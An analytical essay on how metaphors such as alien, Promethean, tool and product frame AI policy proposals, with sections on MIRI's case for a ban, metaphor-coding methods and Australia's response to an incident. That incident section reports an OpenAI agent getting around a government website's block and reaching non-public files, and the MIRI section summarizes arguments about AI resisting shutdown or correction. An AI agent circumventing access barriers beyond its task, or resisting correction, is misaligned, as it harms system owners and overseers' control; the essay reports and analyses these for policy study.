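# Alien, Promethean and tool metaphors in AI policy documents, and the rules they accompany

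## What the metaphors are and which policy choices are at stake

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) for governments often describe it as something else: a tool, a fire, a new species, a demon. Their descriptions vary widely, and so do the rules they ask for. The European Union (2024) wrote, in an explanatory paragraph at the start of its AI Act, that AI should "serve as a tool for people". The Act itself lets companies sell most AI systems in Europe, under conditions. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, describes artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, in nearly the opposite way. It argues that whoever builds ASI will not own it in any useful sense, because "the ASI has you". MIRI's researchers want a worldwide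 ban on building it.

The writers may have chosen the ban and the sales conditions on other grounds and found images for them afterwards, even though the ban seems to follow from the second picture and the sales conditions from the first.

### Five frames and two questions

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, calls the familiar thing the source and the thing to be understood the target. In "AI is fire", fire is the source and AI the target. An entailment is a conclusion carried over from the source to the target, for example that AI is useful and spreads, as fire does. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has sorted 55 metaphors for AI. Some metaphors are so common that people rarely notice them, and Nerlich's examples include "learning" and "neural network".

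A frame is a way of presenting an issue, and a metaphor is only one means of building it. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, a study of news about medical AI, lists the four parts of a frame identified by the communication scholar Robert Entman: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A writer can supply all four without metaphor, by choosing which facts to stress and which to omit.

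Five frames matter most for AI policy.

| Frame | What AI is | Does it have aims of its own? | Who holds the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | A nonhuman mind that people may not understand | Yes | The AI |
| Godlike | A being whose power exceeds human understanding or control | Usually | The AI, overwhelmingly |
| Promethean | An immense power, like stolen fire | No | Whoever seizes it |
| Tool | An instrument | No | The people and institutions using it |
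| Product | Something made and sold | No | The maker, who answers for safety and defects |

MIRI's essay describes superintelligence in alien terms, as behaving like "a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life". Elon Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon" comes close to the godlike frame. Senator Bernie Sanders included it in the findings of a bill, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The next finding quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that humanity is about to be "handed almost unimaginable power". That description is Promethean because people end up holding the power. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, invokes the myth by name. The European sentence about serving people is the plainest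 example of the tool frame. Representative Greg Casar uses the product frame when he complains, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". His comparison treats AI as something that businesses sell and inspectors check.

*Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, describes a scheme by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra that places AI metaphors on a single scale, from tool through organism and human to mythical. This scale works well for measuring how much agency people attribute to a machine. But the Promethean metaphor of stolen fire has no obvious place on it, because fire has enormous power but no agency. This is why two questions are used here instead of one.

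Who holds the power also directly affects policy. MIRI's researchers observe that whoever builds an ordinary powerful technology "has" it and can use it against rivals. Building AI first is a large advantage if AI works the same way, but no advantage if the AI itself holds the power. MIRI therefore rejects the idea that the right people need only build it before the wrong ones.

Some of these categories overlap. Alien and godlike descriptions differ mainly in whether they stress the strangeness of the mind or the scale of its power, and MIRI's essay uses both a summoned demon and a new species. Tool and product descriptions may concern the same chatbot, but when something goes wrong, "tool" directs attention to the user and "product" to the manufacturer.

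The table leaves out loss-of-control language because it need not be metaphorical. When Sanders's office describes a bill to stop companies building "machines humans cannot control", the phrase can be as literal as a warning that a car has no brakes. A single document can also use several frames. In the same press release, Sanders calls these machines "products".

### Prometheus, Pandora and Frankenstein

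The oldest versions of the Prometheus story disagree about whether the theft of fire was a good thing. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, Zeus hides fire from men and Prometheus steals it back in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus calls the stolen fire "a great plague" and punishes men for it. The gods make a woman, Pandora, and send her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. Prometheus had warned him never to accept a gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts her and understands his mistake only afterwards. Pandora lifts the lid of a jar (a box in later versions), and sickness and sorrow come out, while hope stays inside. Men had lived without hard toil or disease before this, so in Hesiod's telling the theft left them worse off.

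The tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, traditionally credited to Aeschylus, presents the same theft as a rescue. Its Prometheus claims that people lived like ants in sunless caves until he taught them numbers, writing, medicine, sailing and the use of metals. *Ecological Marxism and Prometheus Unbound* treats this hero as a rebel against the gods, and objects that the modern capitalist view has made him a symbol of technology and power. Plato's version, in the *Protagoras*, might suit a regulator better, because people receive fire and craft but cannot live together in peace until Zeus sends Hermes to bring them justice. Pattoni's *Manipolazioni di un mito*, a study of the myth's many reworkings, finds directly opposed interpretations in the oldest texts, so neither the cautious nor the enthusiastic can claim that theirs is the original.

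Mary Shelley subtitled her novel *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus". Romantic Circles' *Modern Prometheus*, a scholarly note on the phrase, separates two strands of the myth, one in which Prometheus makes human beings out of clay and animates them with stolen fire, and another in which he steals fire to free humanity from dependence on the gods. The novel combines them. Its scientist, Victor Frankenstein, warns a listener "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", then recalls finding "so astonishing a power placed within my hands". At that moment he fits the Promethean metaphor, as a man holding a power. Once his creature goes off with wishes of its own, the story is much closer to the alien metaphor. Mary's husband, Percy Bysshe Shelley, used the myth to celebrate Prometheus rather than to warn. He began *Prometheus Unbound* barely nine months after the novel appeared,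 and his preface presents Prometheus as a model of moral and intellectual perfection.

Both can also appear in a single speech. In *Pangs of Science*, written while he was president of the US National Academy of Sciences, Handler praised fire as the gift that made the toolmaker, the traveller and the food grower possible. He then told how the gods created Pandora to keep people from fully enjoying it. In his version, the gods' scheming causes the harm, not the fire.

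Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* puts warnings about Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and "runaway science" under one heading. It lists a separate "social progress" frame, in which science improves life or solves problems. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?* applied both frames to American focus groups discussing deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of real people made with AI. It took social progress as a sign of a positive attitude and Pandora's box as a sign of a negative one.

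It is less clear which policy follows from each attitude. Nisbet and Scheufele describe two versions of the Pandora frame, a call for precaution and a fatalistic view that the path is settled and action is futile. Precaution fits a ban or a pause, while fatalism fits doing nothing, or possibly a race, since a government that thinks the technology is coming anyway may prefer to have it first.

John Dryzek, a political theorist who studies environmental debates, uses "Promethean" in yet another sense. His chapter *Growth Unlimited* describes a discourse of unlimited confidence that people and their technologies can overcome any problem, including the limits of the natural world. People can hold this view without mentioning Prometheus, and it can be so ingrained that nobody thinks to state it. In a later edition of the chapter, under the same title, Dryzek links the discourse to market economists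 and notes its influence on government in the United States. He also describes a newer variety in which the state helps to bring natural systems under human control, for example through geoengineering.

A writer can easily be Promethean in one sense and not the other. A strategist who compares AI to stolen fire and fears that it will burn the thief uses the Promethean frame but doesn't share Dryzek's Promethean confidence. An economist who expects AI to keep growth going indefinitely does share it, even if they frame AI as a tool.

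### The policies

A deployment ban forbids releasing or using some kind of AI system, and a moratorium temporarily halts development or use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, contains both. It would permanently outlaw developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

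How much such a law would forbid depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A machine with no aims could meet the first test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is narrower. It would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. So even people who picture superintelligence as a hostile species may be content to leave much of today's AI in use.

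The demon metaphor appears in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop the construction of new data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

A national champion is a domestic firm or programme that a state supports to help it compete with foreign rivals. The support might be money, cheap electricity, government contracts or relief from rules. CNAS calls for the United States to widen its lead over China in computing power, data, talent and institutions, a goal that a government could pursue with or without a national champion.

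Testing and disclosure duties require a developer to examine a system for dangers, or to tell a regulator, a customer or the public how it works and what the tests found. The AI Act imposes such duties. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, the Act's annexes cover the technical documentation required of makers of general-purpose models and the information they must give to companies that build those models into their own systems. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to simplify how its rules take effect.

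A liability regime determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Under a fault rule, the injured person must show that somebody was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, and proof that a defect caused the injury may be enough. Both apply after the harm has occurred, although the prospect of paying can make a company more careful beforehand.

Light regulation imposes few AI-specific duties and relies mostly on existing law and voluntary commitments. In practice it can overlap with industrial policy, because a government that keeps its rules light to help domestic firms outcompete foreign ones is doing something close to supporting national champions.

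### Accompanying, predicting and causing

A frame accompanies a proposal when both appear in the same document. A single reading can establish this, but it is a weak finding because one document can contain several frames. MIRI's essay includes a new-species metaphor and a demand for a ban, but it also refers to a chess program, a tiger and crabgrass.

A frame predicts a proposal if, across many documents, knowing the frame improves a guess about the proposal. For the alien frame to predict a ban, P(ban | alien frame) has to be greater than P(ban | any other frame). If eight out of ten documents that use the alien frame call for a ban, that figure means little if eight out of ten that use the tool frame do too. It means even less if somebody chose the ten alien-frame documents because they were well-known calls for a ban.

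If a researcher uses the remedy, the fourth part of a frame in Entman's definition, to decide which frame a text belongs to, the frame will predict the remedy by construction. *Utopian or dystopian?*, a study of news about the metaverse, describes two approaches in earlier work on AI. Chuan, Tsai and Chou, who studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, recorded topics, evaluations, risks and benefits as separate variables. Köstler and Ossewaarde assembled whole frames from Entman's elements. Whole frames are good for describing a debate, but a prediction about remedies can fail only if the researcher records the description and the remedy separately.

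The strongest claim is that a metaphor causes a policy proposal, meaning that the proposal would change if the metaphor changed and everything else stayed the same. But a shared belief could explain both. A person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will want a ban, and will probably also use frightening images. The order may also be reversed, as when an official who has already decided to fund a domestic AI firm looks for a Promethean metaphor to support the decision.

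*Metaphors for AI* reports a study by Cheng and colleagues, who collected over 12,000 metaphors from Americans across 12 months. How warm and competent the metaphors made AI seem predicted trust in AI and adoption of it, beyond what demographics predicted. *Metaphors for AI* takes this as evidence that metaphors can be used to manipulate trust. The regression by itself does not establish that metaphors cause trust, since people who already trust a chatbot are more likely to call it a friend.

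Experiments provide stronger evidence, at least about audiences. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites survey and laboratory experiments in which the framing of news issues changed people's attitudes, and a review of longitudinal studies in which the effects persisted beyond the first exposure. These findings concern people who read frames chosen by someone else, whereas those who draft bills and strategies choose their own. A metaphor could win public support for a ban that its author would have proposed anyway.

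## How a metaphor can lead to a policy, and how it is identified in a text

Someone can call AI a demon without being committed to a moratorium on data centres. A metaphor would lead to such a policy through several steps, which linguists, planners and communication scholars have described separately. Their theories explain how a metaphor could lead to a policy, but they do not prove that any metaphor has.

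### From the metaphor to the remedy

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people use metaphors to reason as well as to decorate their speech. Their best-known example is "argument is war". English speakers attack a position, shoot down a point, and win or lose. The metaphor highlights the contest in an argument and hides the cooperation, such as the time the other person gives you. Daniel Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) stresses that a metaphor's entailments bring a whole logic with them, so anyone who accepts the war metaphor already knows what counts as a defence or a defeat. Similarly, "the AI race" emphasises speed and may lead people to overlook safety.

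Donald Schön, who taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more interested in how people get from seeing a situation in a certain way to prescribing what to do about it. In a 1979 essay he called a metaphor "generative" when it leads people to notice new things and so to new explanations or inventions. His first example was a paintbrush with synthetic bristles that applied paint unevenly. The researchers working on it made little progress until one of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. They then looked at the spaces between the bristles, where the paint flows, and at how the bristles bend, and redesigned the brush.

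Schön thought that social policy works the same way, with more at stake. A planner who sees a poor neighbourhood as blighted thinks of it as diseased, and the cure is to clear it. Another planner sees the same streets as a natural community, full of ties between neighbours, and wants to protect it. Each has decided what the problem is, and after that the recommendation seems obvious. Schön also warned that a planner can reason about disease throughout a report without ever writing "disease". Counting metaphorical words can therefore miss metaphors that shape a report's recommendations.

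Robert Entman's four parts of a frame (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy) are a useful checklist. In a 1993 article, he illustrated them with the Cold War frame in American news. A foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their aggression was the moral failing, and American support for the other side was the remedy. He added that a text need not contain all four. An analyst who finds a problem and a cause but no remedy should record the remedy as missing and not infer it from what similar texts usually recommend.

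Musk's comparison of AI to a summoned demon can illustrate all these steps. It highlights the demon's power and the summoner's folly, and hides the fact that AI is software that companies build, test and sell. In this framing, the problem is that something is coming that nobody can command, the summoner is to blame, and the natural remedy is to stop summoning.

But a listener can reject any step in this reasoning. For example, they could accept the comparison to a demon and ask for tighter containment (a stronger magic circle). Musk tried to rule out that response when he made the remark in 2014, adding that the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and that it doesn't work out. Even so, he asked for some regulatory oversight on that occasion, not a moratorium like the one in Sanders's bill.

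### Where metaphors enter policymaking

These theories mostly concern how an individual thinks. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas (2023) looks at institutions and describes five points at which metaphors can affect technology policy.

One way a metaphor can lead to a policy is by influencing what people invent. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and the prevailing view became that computers were "tools to think with", not "thinking machines". Soviet researchers turned to managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, the US military's research agency spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build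 machines that think.

Metaphors can also affect who studies a technology. Lawyers took more interest in software, for example, once people compared code to legal text. Metaphors can also affect which issues get onto the political agenda. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines partly by emphasizing the injuries they cause, but had less success with a similar approach to "killer robots". Once policymakers take up an issue, a comparison can suggest which measures to use. Early debates about nanotechnology drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops, and regulators who call AI a product, as the EU does, turn to product safety law.

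Finally, metaphors can affect how courts apply the law. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures, which suggests copyright infringement. Defenders of the programs said they are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which suggests that no copying of the relevant kind took place. The choice of comparison also matters for chatbots under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A court that treats a chatbot as a search engine may extend the shield to it, but one that treats the chatbot as the author of its answers probably won't.

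Of the five cases, the courts offer the best evidence that a metaphor can change an outcome. A judge usually has to fit a new thing into an existing category and give reasons for the choice, whereas a legislature can create a new category. The other cases are harder to interpret because something else usually changed along with the metaphor. In the Soviet Union, the rejection of thinking machines came with an anti-American campaign that might have held the field back however it was described. Maas cautions that the effect of metaphors has limits, citing an experiment in which people mostly wanted law-and-order policies whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus".

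His report also notes what each of his 55 analogies for AI emphasises to policymakers. Six of them bear on the frames compared here.

| Analogy in Maas's list | What it emphasises |
|---|---|
| Alien | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| Supernatural entity, such as a god or demon | A force beyond human understanding or control |
| Critical strategic asset, such as nuclear weapons | Geopolitics, races between states, proliferation |
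| Generally enabling technology, such as electricity or fire | Wide use, effects on industry, who gains and who loses |
| Product | Business as usual, procurement, product safety rules |
| Tool | Reliability and engineering; AI is not a subject |

Some metaphors come with far more law than others. A government that accepts the product analogy can use existing statutes, inspectors and decades of court decisions. The alien analogy comes with no such law, so officials who accept it have to invent a remedy or borrow one, perhaps from nuclear treaties. There is therefore reason to expect documents that use the product analogy to contain a narrower range of proposals than those that use the alien analogy.

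Fire appears in the list as an enabling technology, beside electricity and the internal combustion engine. This use leaves out the theft in the Prometheus myth and raises questions about industry and income. The Promethean frame also starts from fire but raises questions about who holds the power and who lacks it. An analyst who finds the word "fire" in a strategy therefore still has to find out which of its entailments the author uses. The right-hand column is also weak as evidence of the metaphors' effects, because it gives Maas's own reading of each analogy, supported by examples from the literature, and he did not measure what policymakers took from them.

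Maas's most-discussed precedent is "cyberspace". For over a decade, the US military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas says this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review, makes the slightly weaker claim that the term helped to justify these steps.

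It is safer to say that the metaphor of cyberspace as a domain accompanied the policy than that it caused it. In 2008 malicious software from an infected flash drive spread through classified US military networks, and the Pentagon set up Cyber Command the following year. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, recounted these events in a 2010 article called *Defending a New Domain*, so the metaphor and the attack appear in the same justification. The word "space" did not determine the policy either. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, observes that "cyberspace" could suggest a separate frontier or just another jurisdiction with property rules and state control.

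### Finding and coding metaphors

To claim that a frame predicts a policy, an analyst must first identify the frame reliably. The most explicit method is the Metaphor Identification Procedure (MIP), which the Pragglejaz Group, a team of linguists, published in 2007. The analyst reads the whole text, divides it into words, and works out what each word means in context. They then ask whether the word has a more basic meaning in other contexts, usually one that is more concrete or more closely tied to the body. If the meaning in the text contrasts with the basic meaning but can be understood by comparison with it, the analyst marks the word as metaphorical.

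Under MIP, "tool" counts as a metaphor in the AI Act's phrase "serve as a tool for people" because it refers to software here, while its basic sense is something like a hammer. An analyst would probably mark "serve" as well, because its basic meaning is to work for somebody, as a servant does. The plainest example of the tool frame therefore also hints at a servant, who has a will, unlike a hammer. MIP has no rule for deciding which of the two words matters to the policy.

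The procedure is also both too broad and too narrow. It counts "neural network" as a metaphor even if the author never thought about brains. It may not count "AI is like fire", because "fire" keeps its literal meaning within the comparison. A later version, MIPVU, added direct comparisons of this kind. Neither version will detect the metaphor used by Schön's planner, who reasons about disease but never mentions it.

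In critical metaphor analysis, which the linguist Jonathan Charteris-Black set out in 2004, the analyst identifies the metaphors, interprets the patterns they form, and then explains who uses them and for what ideological reasons. The last stage is the most relevant to students of policy, but it has the fewest rules. Stone complains that researchers tend to make up new categories for each study. Charteris-Black found "conflict" metaphors, Cammaerts found "war" and Taiwo found "battle", although they were describing much the same thing, so comparing their counts would show differences in labelling rather than in metaphor use. An analyst who knows that MIRI is demanding a ban in a document may also start to see alien metaphors in sentences that would otherwise look ordinary.

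A partial protection is to give the same passages to two coders who do not know who wrote them or what the authors proposed, and to measure how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that two coders read 100 passages, each marks 10 as alien, and they agree on 90. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 15 passages that at least one coder marked as alien, both marked only five. A high kappa shows that two people applied the same rules consistently, but it does not show that the rules were good.

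Stone made a common list to resolve the muddle of categories. He took 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database descended from Lakoff and Johnson's list, split each at "is" or "are", and sorted the second halves into themes by hand. He then checked the themes against 82 studies of metaphor in political language and adjusted them. The final list has 49 "narrative frames", made up of 22 main headings, such as WAR and JOURNEY, and 27 subdivisions, such as JOURNEY/RACE.

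A shared vocabulary would make studies much easier to compare. But Stone built this vocabulary from general and political metaphors, and it has no heading for alien, tool or product. A coder would have to split the tool frame between MACHINE and OBJECT. The demon and Prometheus both belong under MYTHICAL, in subdivisions for Judeo-Christian and classical myths. These subdivisions separate them by religion, but AI policy needs to distinguish metaphors that give power to the AI from those that give it to the AI's owner.

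Stone acknowledges that he used only English-language studies and that others still need to test whether different coders would sort metaphors the same way. That test matters because he could easily have sorted some metaphors differently. For example, he put "the future of a nation is the path of a boat" under JOURNEY, but it might have gone under MACHINE/TRANSIT. The paper also reverses the usual terms by calling "argument" the source and "war" the target, and its reference for the MetaNet database leads to an unrelated article about sharing data in photonics.

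### Literal claims and literal restatement

These methods are of little use for analysing loss-of-control language that the writer means literally. Under MIP, "control" means nearly the same thing in a sentence about AI as in one about a car. A literal claim can still be false, so classifying the language as literal doesn't settle whether people will lose control of AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the UK Parliament by the minister for AI, is almost entirely literal about the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The minister wrote that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which these agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", and proposed independent testing and a specialist team to respond to major incidents. A reader can see how the proposals follow from the warning without the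 help of a metaphor.

To check how much a proposal depends on its metaphors, an analyst can replace each one with the plainest literal claim that the author would have to defend, and then ask whether the proposal still follows. "We are summoning the demon" might become "we are building systems more capable than we are, and we will not be able to make them do what we want". If that is true, a moratorium still looks sensible, but a reader can now ask for evidence for each half of the sentence. "We must seize this fire before our rivals do" becomes two claims, that the first country to build advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage and that it will be able to control what it has built. Someone who doubts the second claim has little reason to join the race.

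The check works only if the paraphrase is fair, since an unsympathetic analyst can make almost any argument look foolish by restating it badly. The philosopher Max Black argued in the 1950s that some metaphors lose part of their meaning in any paraphrase. Restatement also doesn't measure an argument's influence, since people may have supported a proposal because of the demon metaphor even if the proposal follows from the literal facts.

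### One incident described in three ways

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Grattan (2026), in *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case*, reports that the agent was researching spending on medicines during a training exercise. It interacted with four Australian government sites. When the Medicare site blocked it, it looked for a way around the block and found one. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, adds that it reached public and non-public files. These held general statistics and no personal data.

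OpenAI learned of the breach on 11 August. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, and the responsible minister learned of it about a week later.

In the alien frame, a nonhuman mind wanted what was behind a barrier that people had built and outwitted them, and its makers did not notice for nearly eight weeks. The problem is that the mind has aims nobody gave it. The blame falls on those who let it loose without understanding it, and the remedy is to stop building such minds, at least until somebody can predict what they will do. Fining OpenAI seems beside the point, because a fine does not change what the next mind wants. This version leaves out the person who set the task and the company that gave the agent access to the internet.

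The Promethean version concerns the balance of power. A private American company has something so powerful that it opened a foreign government's files by accident, and Australia has nothing comparable, so the problem is dependence. Australia could respond by backing a national champion, defending its networks with equally powerful AI, or bargaining for a share of the power. The facts fit this version less well, because it requires somebody to wield the power and nobody at OpenAI had decided to open the portal.

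In the defective-product metaphor, the agent is a machine that malfunctioned on a test run and damaged a neighbour's property. The manufacturer discovered the fault in August and waited a month to write to the neighbour. The familiar remedies are safety tests, deadlines for reporting faults, penalties and compensation.

But OpenAI had not yet put the agent on sale when the agent got into the portal. Maas warns that the product frame can miss risks that arise during development, and this breach is an example. A law that applied only once a company released a model would not have covered it.

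### How Australian officials described the breach, and what they proposed

Ministers used several of these descriptions at once. Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents, reports in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office issued a release calling the system "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". "Rogue" and "infiltrated" come close to the alien frame because they suggest a will and some cunning. An unnamed member of the government told Grattan that the incident was a science fiction scenario come to life.

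Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, used a more everyday metaphor, saying that the agent "climbed the fence" around the data. He described personal data as being in a safe and national security secrets as being in a fortress. The metaphor draws attention to the fence, and therefore to the government that put it up. It suggests that the government should build stronger barriers, and it reassures people that their personal data is secure. It leaves out the question of why an agent with a research task would try to get past a barrier. One of the government's early measures fits this focus on barriers. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that departments had to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems.

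Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared the AI to a gun. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he wanted to rule out any argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A gun has no goals of its own, so the blame falls on whoever was careless with it. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a news summary, describes a possible reporting duty for companies whose "products engage in security breaches". The phrase mixes two frames, since "products" suggests tools and "engage in" suggests agents.

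The most literal account of loss of control came from civil servants. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, warns that advancing AI systems will probably continue to behave in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines. Ministers also announced a safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and they are considering requiring companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to keep them secure at every stage of development. The security duty would cover the gap in the product frame.

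The reviewers also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be liable for bribes that its employees or agents pay. In the AI version, the model takes the employee's place. None of the five frames quite covers this role, because the model engages in conduct, unlike a defective product, and has an employer, unlike an alien.

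The package therefore consists of testing, disclosure and liability, along with better computer security, and contains no ban or pause. The reviewers even advised the government to keep encouraging AI companies to do research in Australia, because this would give the government more leverage over them. They also wanted agencies to use AI more in cyber defence, which is about as close as Australia came to the Promethean remedy. An analyst who relied only on the words "rogue" and "infiltrated" would have predicted the wrong policy.

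Restating the incident literally helps to explain why. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) provides much of the literal version: during internal training and evaluation, its models "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to". The company had an interest in mild language, so a fair restatement should add that the agent got round an obstacle and that OpenAI took a month to tell anyone in Australia. Those facts alone readily support a reporting deadline and a review of old systems. They also support the new offence, if existing criminal law requires a person who intended to break in. Ministers could have kept every proposal without using the rogue, fence and loaded gun metaphors in their speeches.

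They might have made many of the same proposals without the breach. Albanese had given a speech called *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) on 15 July, almost four weeks before OpenAI discovered what its agent had done. When the news came out in September, he was already pressing other governments to act on AI at the United Nations in New York. Grattan judged that the breach strongly reinforced his case for tough guardrails.

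## Documents that treat AI as an alien or uncontrollable being

Australian ministers called an AI agent rogue, then proposed tests, reporting deadlines and penalties. MIRI's researchers, the campaign group ControlAI and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are among those who describe AI in similar terms but want governments to forbid the most advanced kinds. They all use both imagery and literal claims, so a reader can check which of the two supports the ban.

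### MIRI's case for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the alien metaphor its best-known form in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023. He asked readers to picture a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization", thinking millions of times faster than people and confined at first to computers. Musk and many others had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

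*The Problem* reaches a similar conclusion through a longer argument, which starts with AI capability. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In three days, for example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to being better than any human player.

They then argue that a system able to carry out long, difficult projects will behave as though it has goals, meaning only that it keeps steering the world towards a particular outcome, whatever gets in the way. Stockfish, a chess program, does this on a chessboard without any human-like desires. Such a system would treat a person who tries to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle, because either step would make the original goal harder to reach.

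The argument also depends on developers being unable to reliably choose an AI's goals. They train a neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than programming its goals directly, and they cannot tell from the result what its goals are. Many different goals would produce good behaviour in training. MIRI's researchers compare this with evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food.

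The researchers expect a superintelligence with the wrong goal to use up the resources that people need to live, without any malice. They also doubt that anyone could learn from the mistake. Engineers normally improve AI by letting it fail and correcting it. But testing a system while it has no chance of taking over reveals little about what it would do once it had one, so the first informative test might also be fatal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon.

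The researchers blame the companies that scale up AI systems without understanding them, rather than the systems themselves.

They propose a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. As an immediate step, they want governments to build an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects. Governments would have to find out who is doing the work, track the computer chips, and confine advanced development to a limited number of monitored sites. Under MIRI's more detailed draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training, verify where the chips are and how they are being used, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed whether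 such measures could give people more time.

A literal version of the essay might read: "Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. These systems will pursue outcomes that nobody chose and will resist correction, and a serious failure would be permanent." If this is true, removing the new species and the demon does not weaken the case for a ban. The ban has to be worldwide because one project anywhere would be enough to cause such a failure.

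The essay's argument depends on some of its analogies more than others. The demon could be left out, because it only illustrates a claim that the researchers state plainly elsewhere, that a developer may try to give an AI one goal and end up with an unrelated one. The comparison with evolution serves as evidence, because evolution is a real process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that wanted others. Without that comparison, the claim that training will go wrong in the same way loses much of its support, so a critic has to answer it.

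### ControlAI and the lawmakers in London

ControlAI seeks much the same ban by persuading legislators. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, called on governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It also proposed banning AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can break out of the environment their developers run them in.

A campaign for the UK government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat attracted attention in July 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing it. No British authority recognised AI as a security threat that month, and official recognition was still the campaign's goal. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, described such recognition as part of what success would mean to her.

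The other half of Berger's programme was "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. A country that fears an uncontrollable mind would not obviously want to build one, so this half fits the Promethean frame much better. The two halves can be consistent if Britain invests in AI well below superintelligence, but someone then has to decide where superintelligence begins.

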